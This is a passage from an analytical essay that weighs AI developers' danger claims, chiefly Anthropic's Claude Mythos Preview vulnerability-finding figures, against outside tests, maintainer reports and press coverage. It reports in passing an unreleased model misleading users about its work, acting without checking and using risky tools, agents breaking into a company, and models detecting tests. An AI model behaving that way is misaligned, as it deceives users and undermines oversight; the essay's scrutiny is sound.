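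Misuse would also have been hard to detect. OpenAI estimated that a practical detector of machine-written text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while the accuracy of existing detectors was in the low to mid-90s. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written. A detector that is right 95% of the time would catch 95 of them but wrongly flag 495 posts by people, so most of its alarms would be false. A disaster on the scale some headlines implied would have been noticed, but a quiet campaign of fake comments could easily have been missed.

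Even if nobody misused GPT-2, that would be strong evidence against a warning only if the warning had said serious misuse was likely. Someone who gave it a 10% chance and held the model back as a precaution also expected that none would occur. Suppose a listener thinks a warning that puts the chance at 10% and a skeptic who puts it at 1% are equally likely to be right. If no misuse follows, the listener's belief in the warning should fall only from 50% to 48%. If the warning had put the chance at 90%, that belief should fall to 9%.

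OpenAI was taking a precaution. It said that it could imagine malicious uses and was unsure of its decision, but it gave no probability. Howard, who set out the case for release, came much closer to making a forecast. The better criticism of OpenAI, which Howard, Huyen and Cohen made in different ways, is that the precaution did little to stop the people most able to do harm while it kept the model from those who wanted to study it. That criticism would hold whether or not anyone later misused GPT-2.

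OpenAI may still have lost credibility over a forecast it never made. Clark told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that if none existed they would have to create them. GPT-2 was partly a rehearsal for such work. OpenAI called it an experiment, but many people took it as a warning and judged it as one when the full model came out in November.

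## Claude Mythos Preview and the evidence that followed the claim

Anthropic's claims of 7 April 2026 were much more specific than OpenAI's claims about GPT-2, which never included a forecast precise enough to be proven wrong. Outsiders have since been able to check several of Anthropic's claims.

Carlini and colleagues described the thousands of flaws as high or critical severity, the top two of four levels, and claimed that Mythos Preview could also exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a working attack the next morning.

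To support this, they described a few patched flaws in full. One had been in OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, in the widely used video library FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and they said it was not critical and would be hard to exploit. They also compared Mythos Preview with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a test of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. In a separate test on Firefox, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6.

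The claim of "thousands" was based on 198 reports that contractors had reviewed by April. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the remaining reports were equally accurate, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. But Anthropic had sent the contractors the flaws that seemed most severe, so the 89% isn't a reliable estimate for the rest. A random sample of 198 would have given a figure accurate to within about four percentage points.

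### The Firefox exploits

The 181 Firefox exploits attributed to Mythos Preview are successful attempts at one task, though many people misread them as 181 different attacks. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie wrote that the model had turned flaws it found in Firefox into 181 usable attacks. According to Anthropic's system card, however, Opus 4.6 had already found the crashes. Researchers sorted them into 50 categories, gave them to Mythos Preview and ran five trials from each category, 250 in all. The figure of 181 matches the number of trials in which the model gained full control.

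Almost every successful trial used the same two bugs, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had already fixed in the next version. Anthropic ran the test again without those bugs. According to *Section 3*, an online guide to the system card's charts, full control fell from 72.4% of trials to 4.4%, although the model still gained at least partial control in most trials. Across both tests, Mythos Preview exploited four bugs and Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. That is a clear improvement, but the bug counts of four and one give a much better idea of its size than the figures of 181 and two.

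The other objection is that the test used a shell without the browser's sandbox, so none of these exploits would by itself have taken over an ordinary user's computer. Carlini and colleagues' best answer was their report that, in a separate case, the model had combined four flaws into an attack that did escape the sandbox. In April they published only a hash of that attack, so this was another claim that nobody could check.

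### Small models and the showcase bugs

Aisle, the security company that replicated some of Anthropic's examples, competes with Anthropic because it runs its own AI system for finding and patching flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Aisle's Stanislav Fort described giving eight small or cheap models the piece of code containing Anthropic's main example, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments). The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model identified the whole problem, while another classified the code as sound.

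Fort acknowledged that these models had an easier task. He had isolated the relevant function and explained what it did, whereas Mythos Preview started from a whole project. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that people citing the study went far beyond its claims, since the study did not show that someone could point a cheap model at a large codebase and get the same results.

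A reader, Chase Brower, then showed that one of the small models still reported a flaw when given the repaired code. Fort tested six models on the repaired code three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Three of the models reported a flaw every time, whether or not the code contained one, so their original success is no evidence that they could recognise the bug. One small model got every run right on both versions of the code, which shows that recognising this particular flaw did not require Mythos Preview.

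Aisle later answered part of the objection about isolated code. Its *System Over Model* reported that small models scanning an entire codebase had repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, and that maintainers had confirmed new bugs. But Fort's tests mostly concerned finding flaws. He thought the real lead of models like Mythos Preview was in building difficult attacks, though he expected the gap to narrow if other models had the same tools.

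### False alarms and missing details

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated tools or published a false-positive rate. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she argued that keeping the model private helped the company's image and prevented experts from validating its claims. Davi Ottenheimer, a security writer, similarly complained in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* that the system card's section on computer security had no zero-day count or false-positive rate.

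Carlini and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory, because a standard tool can automatically confirm that these errors are real. They had not yet seen a false positive in FFmpeg. But the tool can't confirm other kinds of flaw, such as a mistake in the logic that decides who may log in.

Anthropic has since published figures suggesting that reviewers reject fewer than one in ten of the findings they see. Another copy of the model has usually filtered these findings first, and Anthropic has chosen which ones to prioritise. The figures therefore indicate how much of a reviewer's time the model wastes, which matters to maintainers, but not how many false alarms it raised before the filtering. Khlaaf's request for a comparison with existing tools was also reasonable, and the best answer so far comes from one maintainer's experience with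 curl.

Schneier's complaint about secrecy has weakened over time. In mid-April, VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, searched the public CVE catalogue of known flaws. It found 40 entries credited to Anthropic's researchers and only one explicitly attributed to Project Glasswing. One reader of Schneier and Lie's essay suspected that most of the thousands of flaws might be in toy projects abandoned a decade ago. By 2 November, Anthropic counted 230 CVE entries, and the published ones include flaws in the Linux kernel, OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and nginx, all major software projects.

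Schneier and Lie also worried that the model might perform worse on unusual software, such as the code in medical devices, and that an attacker with the right expertise could compensate for that weakness. The public dashboard covers only open-source projects, so it can't be used to check either concern.

### The British government's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had no rival product to sell, tested the model. It had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to gain full control. AISI estimated that the attack would take humans 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps.

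In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. With so few attempts, chance alone would put the newer version ahead by three or more on The Last Ones about 13% of the time, even if the two versions were equally good. The Cooling Tower result is therefore better evidence that the model had improved.

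The networks in AISI's tests were small and undefended, and the attacker began with access to them. The tests are good evidence that Mythos Preview can carry out a long attack on a weak network by itself, but they provide little evidence about how it would perform against a well-defended network or how many zero-days it had found. Other outside testers, whose results appear in the system card, found that an early version could not discover any new way out of a properly configured sandbox with modern patches.

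### Reports from partners and maintainers

In its May update, Anthropic reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) confirmed that the number of fixes was unprecedented but credited "Claude Mythos Preview and other AI models". Mozilla added that only a few months earlier, AI-written bug reports to open-source projects had been known mostly as unwanted slop.

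The model was only partly responsible for the tenfold increase, because Mozilla had also greatly improved how it ran the models and filtered their results, according to PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found*. It is also unclear how serious the 271 flaws were. The official advisory for Firefox 150 contained 41 CVE entries, and Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* noted that only three of them individually credited Anthropic's team using Claude. The trade publication SecurityWeek suggested that the other fixes were mostly for minor defects or flaws that attackers could not realistically reach. A single CVE entry can cover several flaws, so the number of real vulnerabilities may be well above 41, but not all 271 were necessarily dangerous.

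Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, used Claude Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. This is useful evidence because a company has little reason to exaggerate the bugs in its own products. However, the figures come from Anthropic's update, and outsiders can't examine the bugs.

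The least flattering report came from curl, a data transfer program with over twenty billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), wrote that he had accepted an offer of access to the model but, after weeks of waiting, received a scan that somebody else had run for him. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, his team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives about shortcomings already mentioned in curl's documentation, and the last was an ordinary bug. The scan also listed about twenty bugs that were not labelled as vulnerabilities, and very few of these were false positives.

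Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that the model found more advanced flaws than earlier AI tools. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that they had also removed the easier bugs, so the next tool was bound to look worse. Curl was already among the most thoroughly tested programs of its kind, and Stenberg said the model might do much better on other software.

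Still, one out of five is hard to reconcile with a claim that about 90% of findings are real. If each finding independently had that chance, fewer than one five-finding report in 2,000 would contain so few real vulnerabilities. But findings in the same program are not independent, since a model that is wrong about how curl is meant to work will probably repeat the mistake. The reviewers may also use different standards. Anthropic's reviewers count a flaw as real even if it falls outside what the software is meant to protect against, and a maintainer may well call the same flaw a false positive.

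### Following the public ledger

Anthropic keeps a dashboard of totals and a ledger of individual findings that it has reported or plans to report. The dashboard began with flaws found by several Claude models, so its totals include flaws found by models other than Mythos Preview. VPN Central's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws* gives the May figures for flaws of all severities. The September figures come from Garrity's VulnCheck article, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

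| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | – | 6,376 |
| Share of reviewed flaws found valid | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Entries in the ledger | – | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | – | 421 | 629 |

A candidate is anything a model has flagged for review. In May, Ottenheimer described the full total as the model's own ungraded output, pointing out that people had checked only about 8% of the candidates. The share found valid applies only to the candidates that were checked.

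The May update also showed that many findings lost their high or critical rating after review. Of the 1,752 that reviewers had examined, only 1,094 (62.4%) kept it, compared with the nearly 1,560 that April's 89% agreement rate would have implied. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical and projected almost 3,900 serious flaws. "Thousands" was therefore still a reasonable estimate, but reviewers had confirmed little more than one thousand by then.

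By early September, Garrity counted 202 fixed findings in the ledger, or 0.8% of all candidates. Maintainers could hardly have fixed most of the rest, because Anthropic had not yet told them about roughly nine in ten candidates. Of the 2,298 ledger findings that were either fixed or reported and awaiting a fix, about 9% had been fixed. That share is also uncertain, because Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when its ledger showed 202. Garrity could not reconcile the two counts, and he suspected that the ledger was partly AI-generated and under-reviewed.

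Garrity also noticed that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than maintainers had fixed, and questioned whether 91.4% of findings could be valid. The withdrawals don't contradict that figure, because they make up 9% of the ledger, about what one would expect if 91% of its entries were valid. But Anthropic may have withdrawn findings for other reasons, and maintainers had not yet dealt with most of the rest, so the withdrawn share could still rise.

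His comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic attributes the gap to project-specific rules that maintainers apply and the model does not have access to. Some maintainers may also prefer not to describe their own software as critically flawed. Neither explanation helps readers of the April announcement who took the model's ratings at face value.

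VulnCheck sells information about which vulnerabilities matter, and Garrity's post ends with an invitation to try its products. The company therefore gains if readers distrust the ratings that Anthropic provides for free. But his counts came from public pages, so anyone could repeat them. He also called AI tools incredibly valuable for finding flaws.

The November ledger compares Claude's severity ratings with those of outside firms for 1,868 findings. The ratings matched exactly for 88.0% of them, almost the same as in April. But of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, the firms rated only 170 (56%) critical and most of the others high. Of all the findings in the ledger's comparison that Claude rated high or critical, the firms also put 96% in one of those two categories, compared with 62.4% in May. That increase may overstate any improvement in the model's judgement, because the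 ledger contains only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and findings that reviewers reject or downgrade are probably less likely to reach it.

Anthropic's reporting process has changed too. In April, Carlini and colleagues said that contractors would manually validate every report before it went out. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or 63%, had gone to maintainers without that independent check. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns that these may include false positives, so the number of reported flaws should not be read as the number of confirmed ones, which is lower.

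### Verdicts on the five questions

The flaws exist in large numbers. Outside firms had confirmed 1,726 by late May and 6,009 by November. Anthropic engaged those firms, so the patches that independent maintainers wrote are stronger evidence, though there are far fewer of them. Anyone who dismissed the April announcement as empty was wrong, but Anthropic did not have that much confirmation when it made the claim. The later totals also include flaws found after April and by other Claude models.

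The April announcement overstated how severe the flaws were. Reviewers and maintainers have lowered many of the model's severity ratings, and its critical ratings have been the least reliable. There are probably still thousands of flaws of high or critical severity, counting those found by Anthropic's partners, but outsiders can check only a small part of that total.

The ability to find zero-days was not new. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* pointed out that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding over 500 of them. Mythos Preview raised the score on a public benchmark for reproducing known flaws from about 67% to 83%, a substantial gain in an existing ability. There is stronger evidence of a large advance in building attacks and completing long ones. Even there, its lead may have been short. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports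 skeptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of security benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release.

AISI's tests make it believable that the model worked largely without human help. For most of the flaws, outsiders still have only Anthropic's account of how the model found them. Some caution is reasonable even if that account is sincere. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that staff had made several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. When the company investigated, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

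None of this shows why Anthropic withheld the model. Real flaws with inflated ratings could have come from a company that sincerely feared its model and trusted the model's judgement too much, or from one that mainly wanted attention.

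## The argument that danger claims are marketing

Many critics argue that Anthropic makes claims about danger because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, and powerful models sell better. Their argument has four premises.

1. A claim that a model is dangerous implies that it is powerful.
2. A reputation for power attracts customers and investors, and may bring rules that favour established developers.
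3. The developer controls the evidence, so outsiders seldom catch an exaggeration.
4. Developers have gone on to release models they had warned about, and no disaster followed.

If all this is true, a developer has a reason to claim a dangerous finding whether or not it has one, so the claim is weak evidence of danger. It doesn't follow that the danger isn't real, though people often draw that conclusion.

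Danger implies power when the danger is hacking, because a model that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for paying defenders. A tendency to deceive users or ignore their instructions is also dangerous, but it doesn't imply power, and few companies would pay more for a model that has it.

### Who makes the argument

In June, when Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview with added safeguards, Marcus described the pattern as "Scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He pointed out that some people who wrote OpenAI's 2019 post on GPT-2 had since moved to Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, and he accused them of repeating the same trick for seven years. He also noted that Anthropic's valuation had leapt after the Mythos announcement. But the company's revenue growth also gave investors reason to pay more. Its revenue for the first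 nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to Moran (2026) in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.

A later release is also poor evidence that a warning was insincere, because a sincere developer would release the model too once it trusted its safeguards. Suppose a sincere developer has a 90% chance of releasing within a year and an insincere one is certain to. After a release, a listener who had thought sincerity and insincerity equally likely should lower the probability of sincerity only from 50% to 47%. They would learn more from whether the safeguards work. Marcus wrote that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on", but he didn't say how well they performed.

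Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a different accusation in April. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he called the restricted release "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to telling people you are about to drop a bomb on them, then offering them a shelter for $100 million. Taken literally, Altman was accusing Anthropic of profiting from a danger rather than inventing one, because the bomb in his comparison is real.

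Altman was also a competitor who had given such warnings himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and mentions that he signed a statement on the risk of extinction in 2023. His inconsistency is a reason to be wary of his judgement on a rival, but it isn't evidence about what Mythos Preview could do.

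In The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the columnist Parmy Olson argued that candour can be a sales technique. Studies going back to the 1940s found that people are more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses of their case, especially with sceptical audiences. Her argument is plausible, but it makes the marketing theory hard to test. If a developer is selling its model both when it calls it safe and when it calls it dangerous, a listener has no more reason to distrust the warning than the reassurance. Olson conceded that it was difficult to judge, without any insight into the model, how far Anthropic's warnings were scaremongering.

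Critics can help advertise a company's technology. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* discussed "criti-hype", a term from an essay by Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. It means criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a technology's power but presents that power as a threat. The critic may be sincere and have nothing to sell. Schneier and Lie, for example, criticized Anthropic's secrecy, but their misreading of the Firefox figure made the model sound more formidable than the company's own system card did.

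Vinsel also lamented, in a 2024 piece summarised in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, that academics who denounce the harms of technology tend to study the latest hyped inventions instead of things that already hurt people. This is a fair point about priorities, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular warning is true, since a critic who repeats an accurate claim about a dangerous technology isn't hyping it.

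### Four accusations under one name

Someone who calls a warning "marketing" may mean that the developer is lying, that it sincerely overestimates the danger, that it believes its warning and also profits from it, or that it is withholding the model for a reason other than the danger.

A developer lies if it says its model is dangerous and knows that it isn't. This accusation is the hardest to reconcile with what insiders say. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher quit in September, warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* relayed an Axios report in which several employees of frontier developers worried that executives would choose profit over safety. It would be strange for staff to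 think their employers took a danger too lightly if the employers had made it up. These fears mostly concern future or unreleased models, though, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone lied about Mythos Preview.

A company can exaggerate a danger without meaning to deceive anyone if it checks flattering results less carefully than embarrassing ones. The severity ratings for Mythos Preview's findings, which reviewers later lowered, could easily have come about this way.

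According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also needed to avoid disaster. A company that believes this can time a warning to suit its business without saying anything false.

Finally, a developer may withhold a model because it lacks the computing capacity to serve it, or to keep rivals from studying it. Anthropic was buying capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes an April agreement to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, and agreements between May and October to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business. A fast-growing company would probably have signed such deals anyway, so they don't show why Anthropic kept Mythos Preview private. A shortage also can't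 explain why Claude Fable 5 refuses prompts only on certain dangerous subjects, which saves little computing power compared with raising prices or limiting everyone's use.

### Revenue, regulation and the share offering

Alex Kantrowitz replied to the marketing theory in September in his newsletter, Big Technology. He thought the chance of AI killing everyone could not be quantified and that predictions of it were, for now, science fiction. But he argued that the warnings were "a massive failure" if they were meant as marketing, because politicians were using them to call for hearings and pauses just when developers needed fast growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares.

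His reply mainly concerns employees who speak out, and a company has much less control over them than over a product announcement. Anthropic chose the date, partners and examples for its April announcement, so evidence that a researcher's resignation hurt the company doesn't show that the announcement did.

Kantrowitz also expected the warnings to slow the momentum of both companies' share offerings. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that Altman signalled OpenAI would not go ahead with its listing amid mounting safety risks. Anthropic went ahead in November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial offering on record. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) says the offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all potential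 shares, below the $2 trillion people had discussed in early October. The first trade, at $111.50, raised the valuation to roughly $2 trillion. The warnings didn't prevent a successful offering, but nobody can tell from one share price whether they raised the price, lowered it or made no difference.

Warnings do not clearly bring favourable rules. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which cites Politico, Anthropic told investors that its public positions on safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and unfavourable treatment in government purchasing. However, a developer can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that rarely applies to it. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic proposed a safety bill that would apply only after 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

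Lost revenue is a costly signal of danger only if a developer without a dangerous model would lose more by withholding its model. Suppose a dangerous model would earn 10 if released and a mediocre one only 3. The developer of the mediocre model then loses less by keeping it private, and the attention it gets from claiming danger may be worth more than the 3 it gives up.

The comparison changes if the developer would also have to pay for damage caused by releasing the dangerous model. If that damage would cost 12, the developer is better off by 2 if it withholds the model, while a developer with a mediocre model still loses 3 by withholding. If the damage would cost only 5, the first developer loses 5 by withholding, so withholding is again cheaper for the developer pretending that its mediocre model is dangerous. Withholding is therefore convincing only if the developer expects to pay heavily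 for harm, or if outsiders already know from other evidence that the model would have sold well. The AISI tests gave outsiders some evidence of this kind for Mythos Preview.

### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI's behaviour in September is a useful test because the company took several precautions that differed widely in cost. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber capabilities. Two days after the announcement, OpenAI began a wider rollout of a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

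A developer could have called an ordinary model "Critical" and received the same attention. Refusing requests had a greater downside for OpenAI because it would frustrate some security professionals. But people who use the model for writing or routine programming would hardly notice, and the restricted version might seem more desirable to those who couldn't have it. The restriction is reasonable evidence that OpenAI took the risk seriously, but a company interested mainly in publicity could have imposed it too.

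Later that month, OpenAI shelved the October release of an upgrade, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI did this because the model sometimes misled users about what it had done, carried on with tasks without checking with them, and used outside tools when doing so could be risky. The upgrade otherwise wrote better and handled complex jobs more independently than the model on sale.

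This is difficult to explain as advertising. OpenAI gave up an improved product and told customers that its newest model had been dishonest about its work, which gives them little reason to buy the next one. Its loss was limited, since GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale and OpenAI hopes to build future models from the same base. The company also had self-interested reasons for caution. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents, and Florida's attorney general was suing it. But those pressures made the release risky only if the model was likely to misbehave, so a developer with a well-behaved upgrade would have had much less reason to cancel it.

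OpenAI could still have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was disappointing and blamed safety instead. Outsiders can't rule this out because they have no access to the model. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI saw some serious fault in the model, and weaker evidence that the fault was exactly the one Jain described. It is not evidence that the model could have caused a catastrophe, and Jain didn't claim that it could have.

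On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei pledged that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident they were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He gave no date or test that would show whether he had kept his word. Making the pledge required no sacrifice that day, and outsiders will learn more about Anthropic's commitment if the company one day delays a profitable model because of it.

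### Existential risk in a prospectus

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, on 1 June, eight weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. In the version it later made public, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of that version's 335 pages, or 28%, are about risks. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that SpaceX, which owns an AI developer and listed in June, gave 38 of 277 pages, or 14%, to risks.

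An article on The State of AI, a little-known website, argued that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk for five years with little consequence, and that doing so had helped it stand out from competitors. The article said investors should take the warning more seriously in the company's prospectus than in a blog post, because there it was a legal representation to people deciding whether to buy shares.

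But the law may also encourage companies to warn too much. Observer's *Major Tech Companies Are Quietly Warning of A.I. Risks in SEC Filings* (2024) notes that companies often use the risk sections of their filings to prevent shareholder lawsuits. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, says companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Suppose mentioning a risk costs a company 1 in lost investor interest, while leaving it out would cost 100 in lawsuits if the harm occurred. The company should then mention every risk with a chance above 1%. A reader can infer only that the company or its lawyers put the chance above 1%, not whether they put it at 2% or 50%.

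This reasoning doesn't apply to human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue if it happened, and shareholders could hardly complain about the warning if it didn't. Legal liability therefore has little effect on the credibility of that sentence. It matters more for narrower admissions. Anthropic wrote that its models' possible awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Investors could lose money over either problem and sue, and both statements are specific enough to be embarrassing if false.

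The tone of Anthropic's prospectus also fits poorly with the theory that danger impresses investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal business. He thought it was downplaying the danger "quite a lot". If Anthropic believed that fear raised its share price, it had good reason to emphasize the danger in the prospectus. The founders' letter to shareholders does mention danger, saying they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, which reads like a sincere warning used commercially.

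Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" but, Hindustan Times reports, did not say how much it spends on it. That figure would have been more useful than another page of risks. In September, Anthropic had said that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety work during a sample week in July.

### Telling the accusations apart

A developer's motive to exaggerate can make its claim worthless as evidence, but it gives a listener no reason to think the danger less likely than they did before hearing the claim. Motives can't settle the dispute in either direction, because nearly everyone involved has one. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to the developers, called the fears a distraction. Altman was criticising a competitor. Kantrowitz observed that people who speak out against AI companies can win book deals, podcast appearances and jobs at lobby groups, but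 added that this doesn't invalidate their warnings. The companies' motives don't invalidate their warnings either.

Other observations would help to separate the four accusations:

| Accusation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Staff called the model harmless in messages written at the time | Staff expressed the same fears in private |
| Sincere exaggeration | Reviewers of a random sample lower the ratings, and the developer had relied on them in its own plans | The ratings hold up |
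| Sincere warning used commercially | Outsiders confirm the danger, and sales plans shaped the timing of the warning | The developer gives similar warnings when they lose it customers |
| Withholding for another reason | Release follows new computing capacity or a rival's launch, without new safeguards | The developer has spare capacity and still blocks only the dangerous uses |

Much of this evidence is inside the companies, but a court case might make some of it public. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. A developer that had exaggerated the danger to attract customers would then have a strong reason to admit it.

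## How journalists and the public receive the claims

Most people learn about a withheld finding from the news, and coverage often follows a similar pattern. A developer briefs some reporters or gives them early access, then publishes a long document. The first headlines repeat the document's largest number without the conditions attached to it. Experts comment, though most haven't seen the evidence either, and corrections or a backlash follow.

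Coverage of Claude Mythos Preview began with an accidental leak. Jorijn (2026), in the personal blog post *Claude Mythos*, recounts that in March security researchers found roughly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files in a publicly searchable data store. One was a draft announcement that called the new model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic had written this text for the public, so the leak showed only what the company was preparing to claim, although the accidental release may make it seem more candid than a press release.

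### Two articles about one document

Jeff Kampman covered the official announcement for Tom's Hardware the same day, in *Anthropic's latest AI model identifies 'thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities'*. The full headline placed them in "every major operating system and every major web browser". PC Gamer's *Anthropic's new Claude Mythos AI model has apparently found thousands of vulnerabilities* gave a longer quotation, which continued "along with a range of other important pieces of software". Without those words, a reader could easily think all the flaws were in operating systems and browsers.

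Kampman expressed some doubt, writing that more disruption was coming if Anthropic was to be believed. But he didn't mention that the claim of "thousands" was based on 198 reviews, or that Carlini and colleagues had doubts about severity. He also misread the Firefox test, treating the 72.4% of trials that succeeded as a share of the vulnerabilities the model had identified.

Within about a week, the same site, Tom's Hardware, published a much more hostile article by another writer, Jon Martindale, titled *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*. According to the rest of the headline, the claims of thousands of flaws relied on "just 198 manual reviews". Martindale was right that the total was a projection, but he made mistakes of his own.

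| Subject | Kampman | Martindale | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for "thousands" | Not mentioned | 198 reviews, with about 90% exact agreement on severity | 198 reviews, with 89% exact agreement and 98% within one level |
| Linux kernel | An exploit that gives an attacker full control | The model could not exploit any of the flaws | The model failed with one group of flaws but built nearly a dozen working exploits from others |
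| Test of crashes | About 7,000 entry points in a thousand projects | Over 7,000 "software stacks" | About 7,000 entry points in a thousand projects |
| FFmpeg flaw | 16 years old and missed by automated tests | Not critical and hard to exploit | All of these |

Martindale also contrasted the ten most serious results of the crash test with the "thousands" in the announcement. The crash test was a separate benchmark that ran once per entry point, so its results neither support nor contradict the larger number.

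Almost everything Martindale used against Anthropic, including the admission about FFmpeg, had been in the company's own document since the first day. So the tone changed more because the writers selected different material than because of any new evidence. Someone who read both articles would have learned much more than someone who read only one, but many people read just one article, or only its headline.

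Experts can misread such documents too. In their essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Lie wrote that contractors had agreed with the model's severity rating 198 times. There were 198 reports in total, and the contractors gave exactly the same rating as the model on about 176 of them. The error hardly affects the argument, but it shows how easily people can change what a number means when they repeat it.

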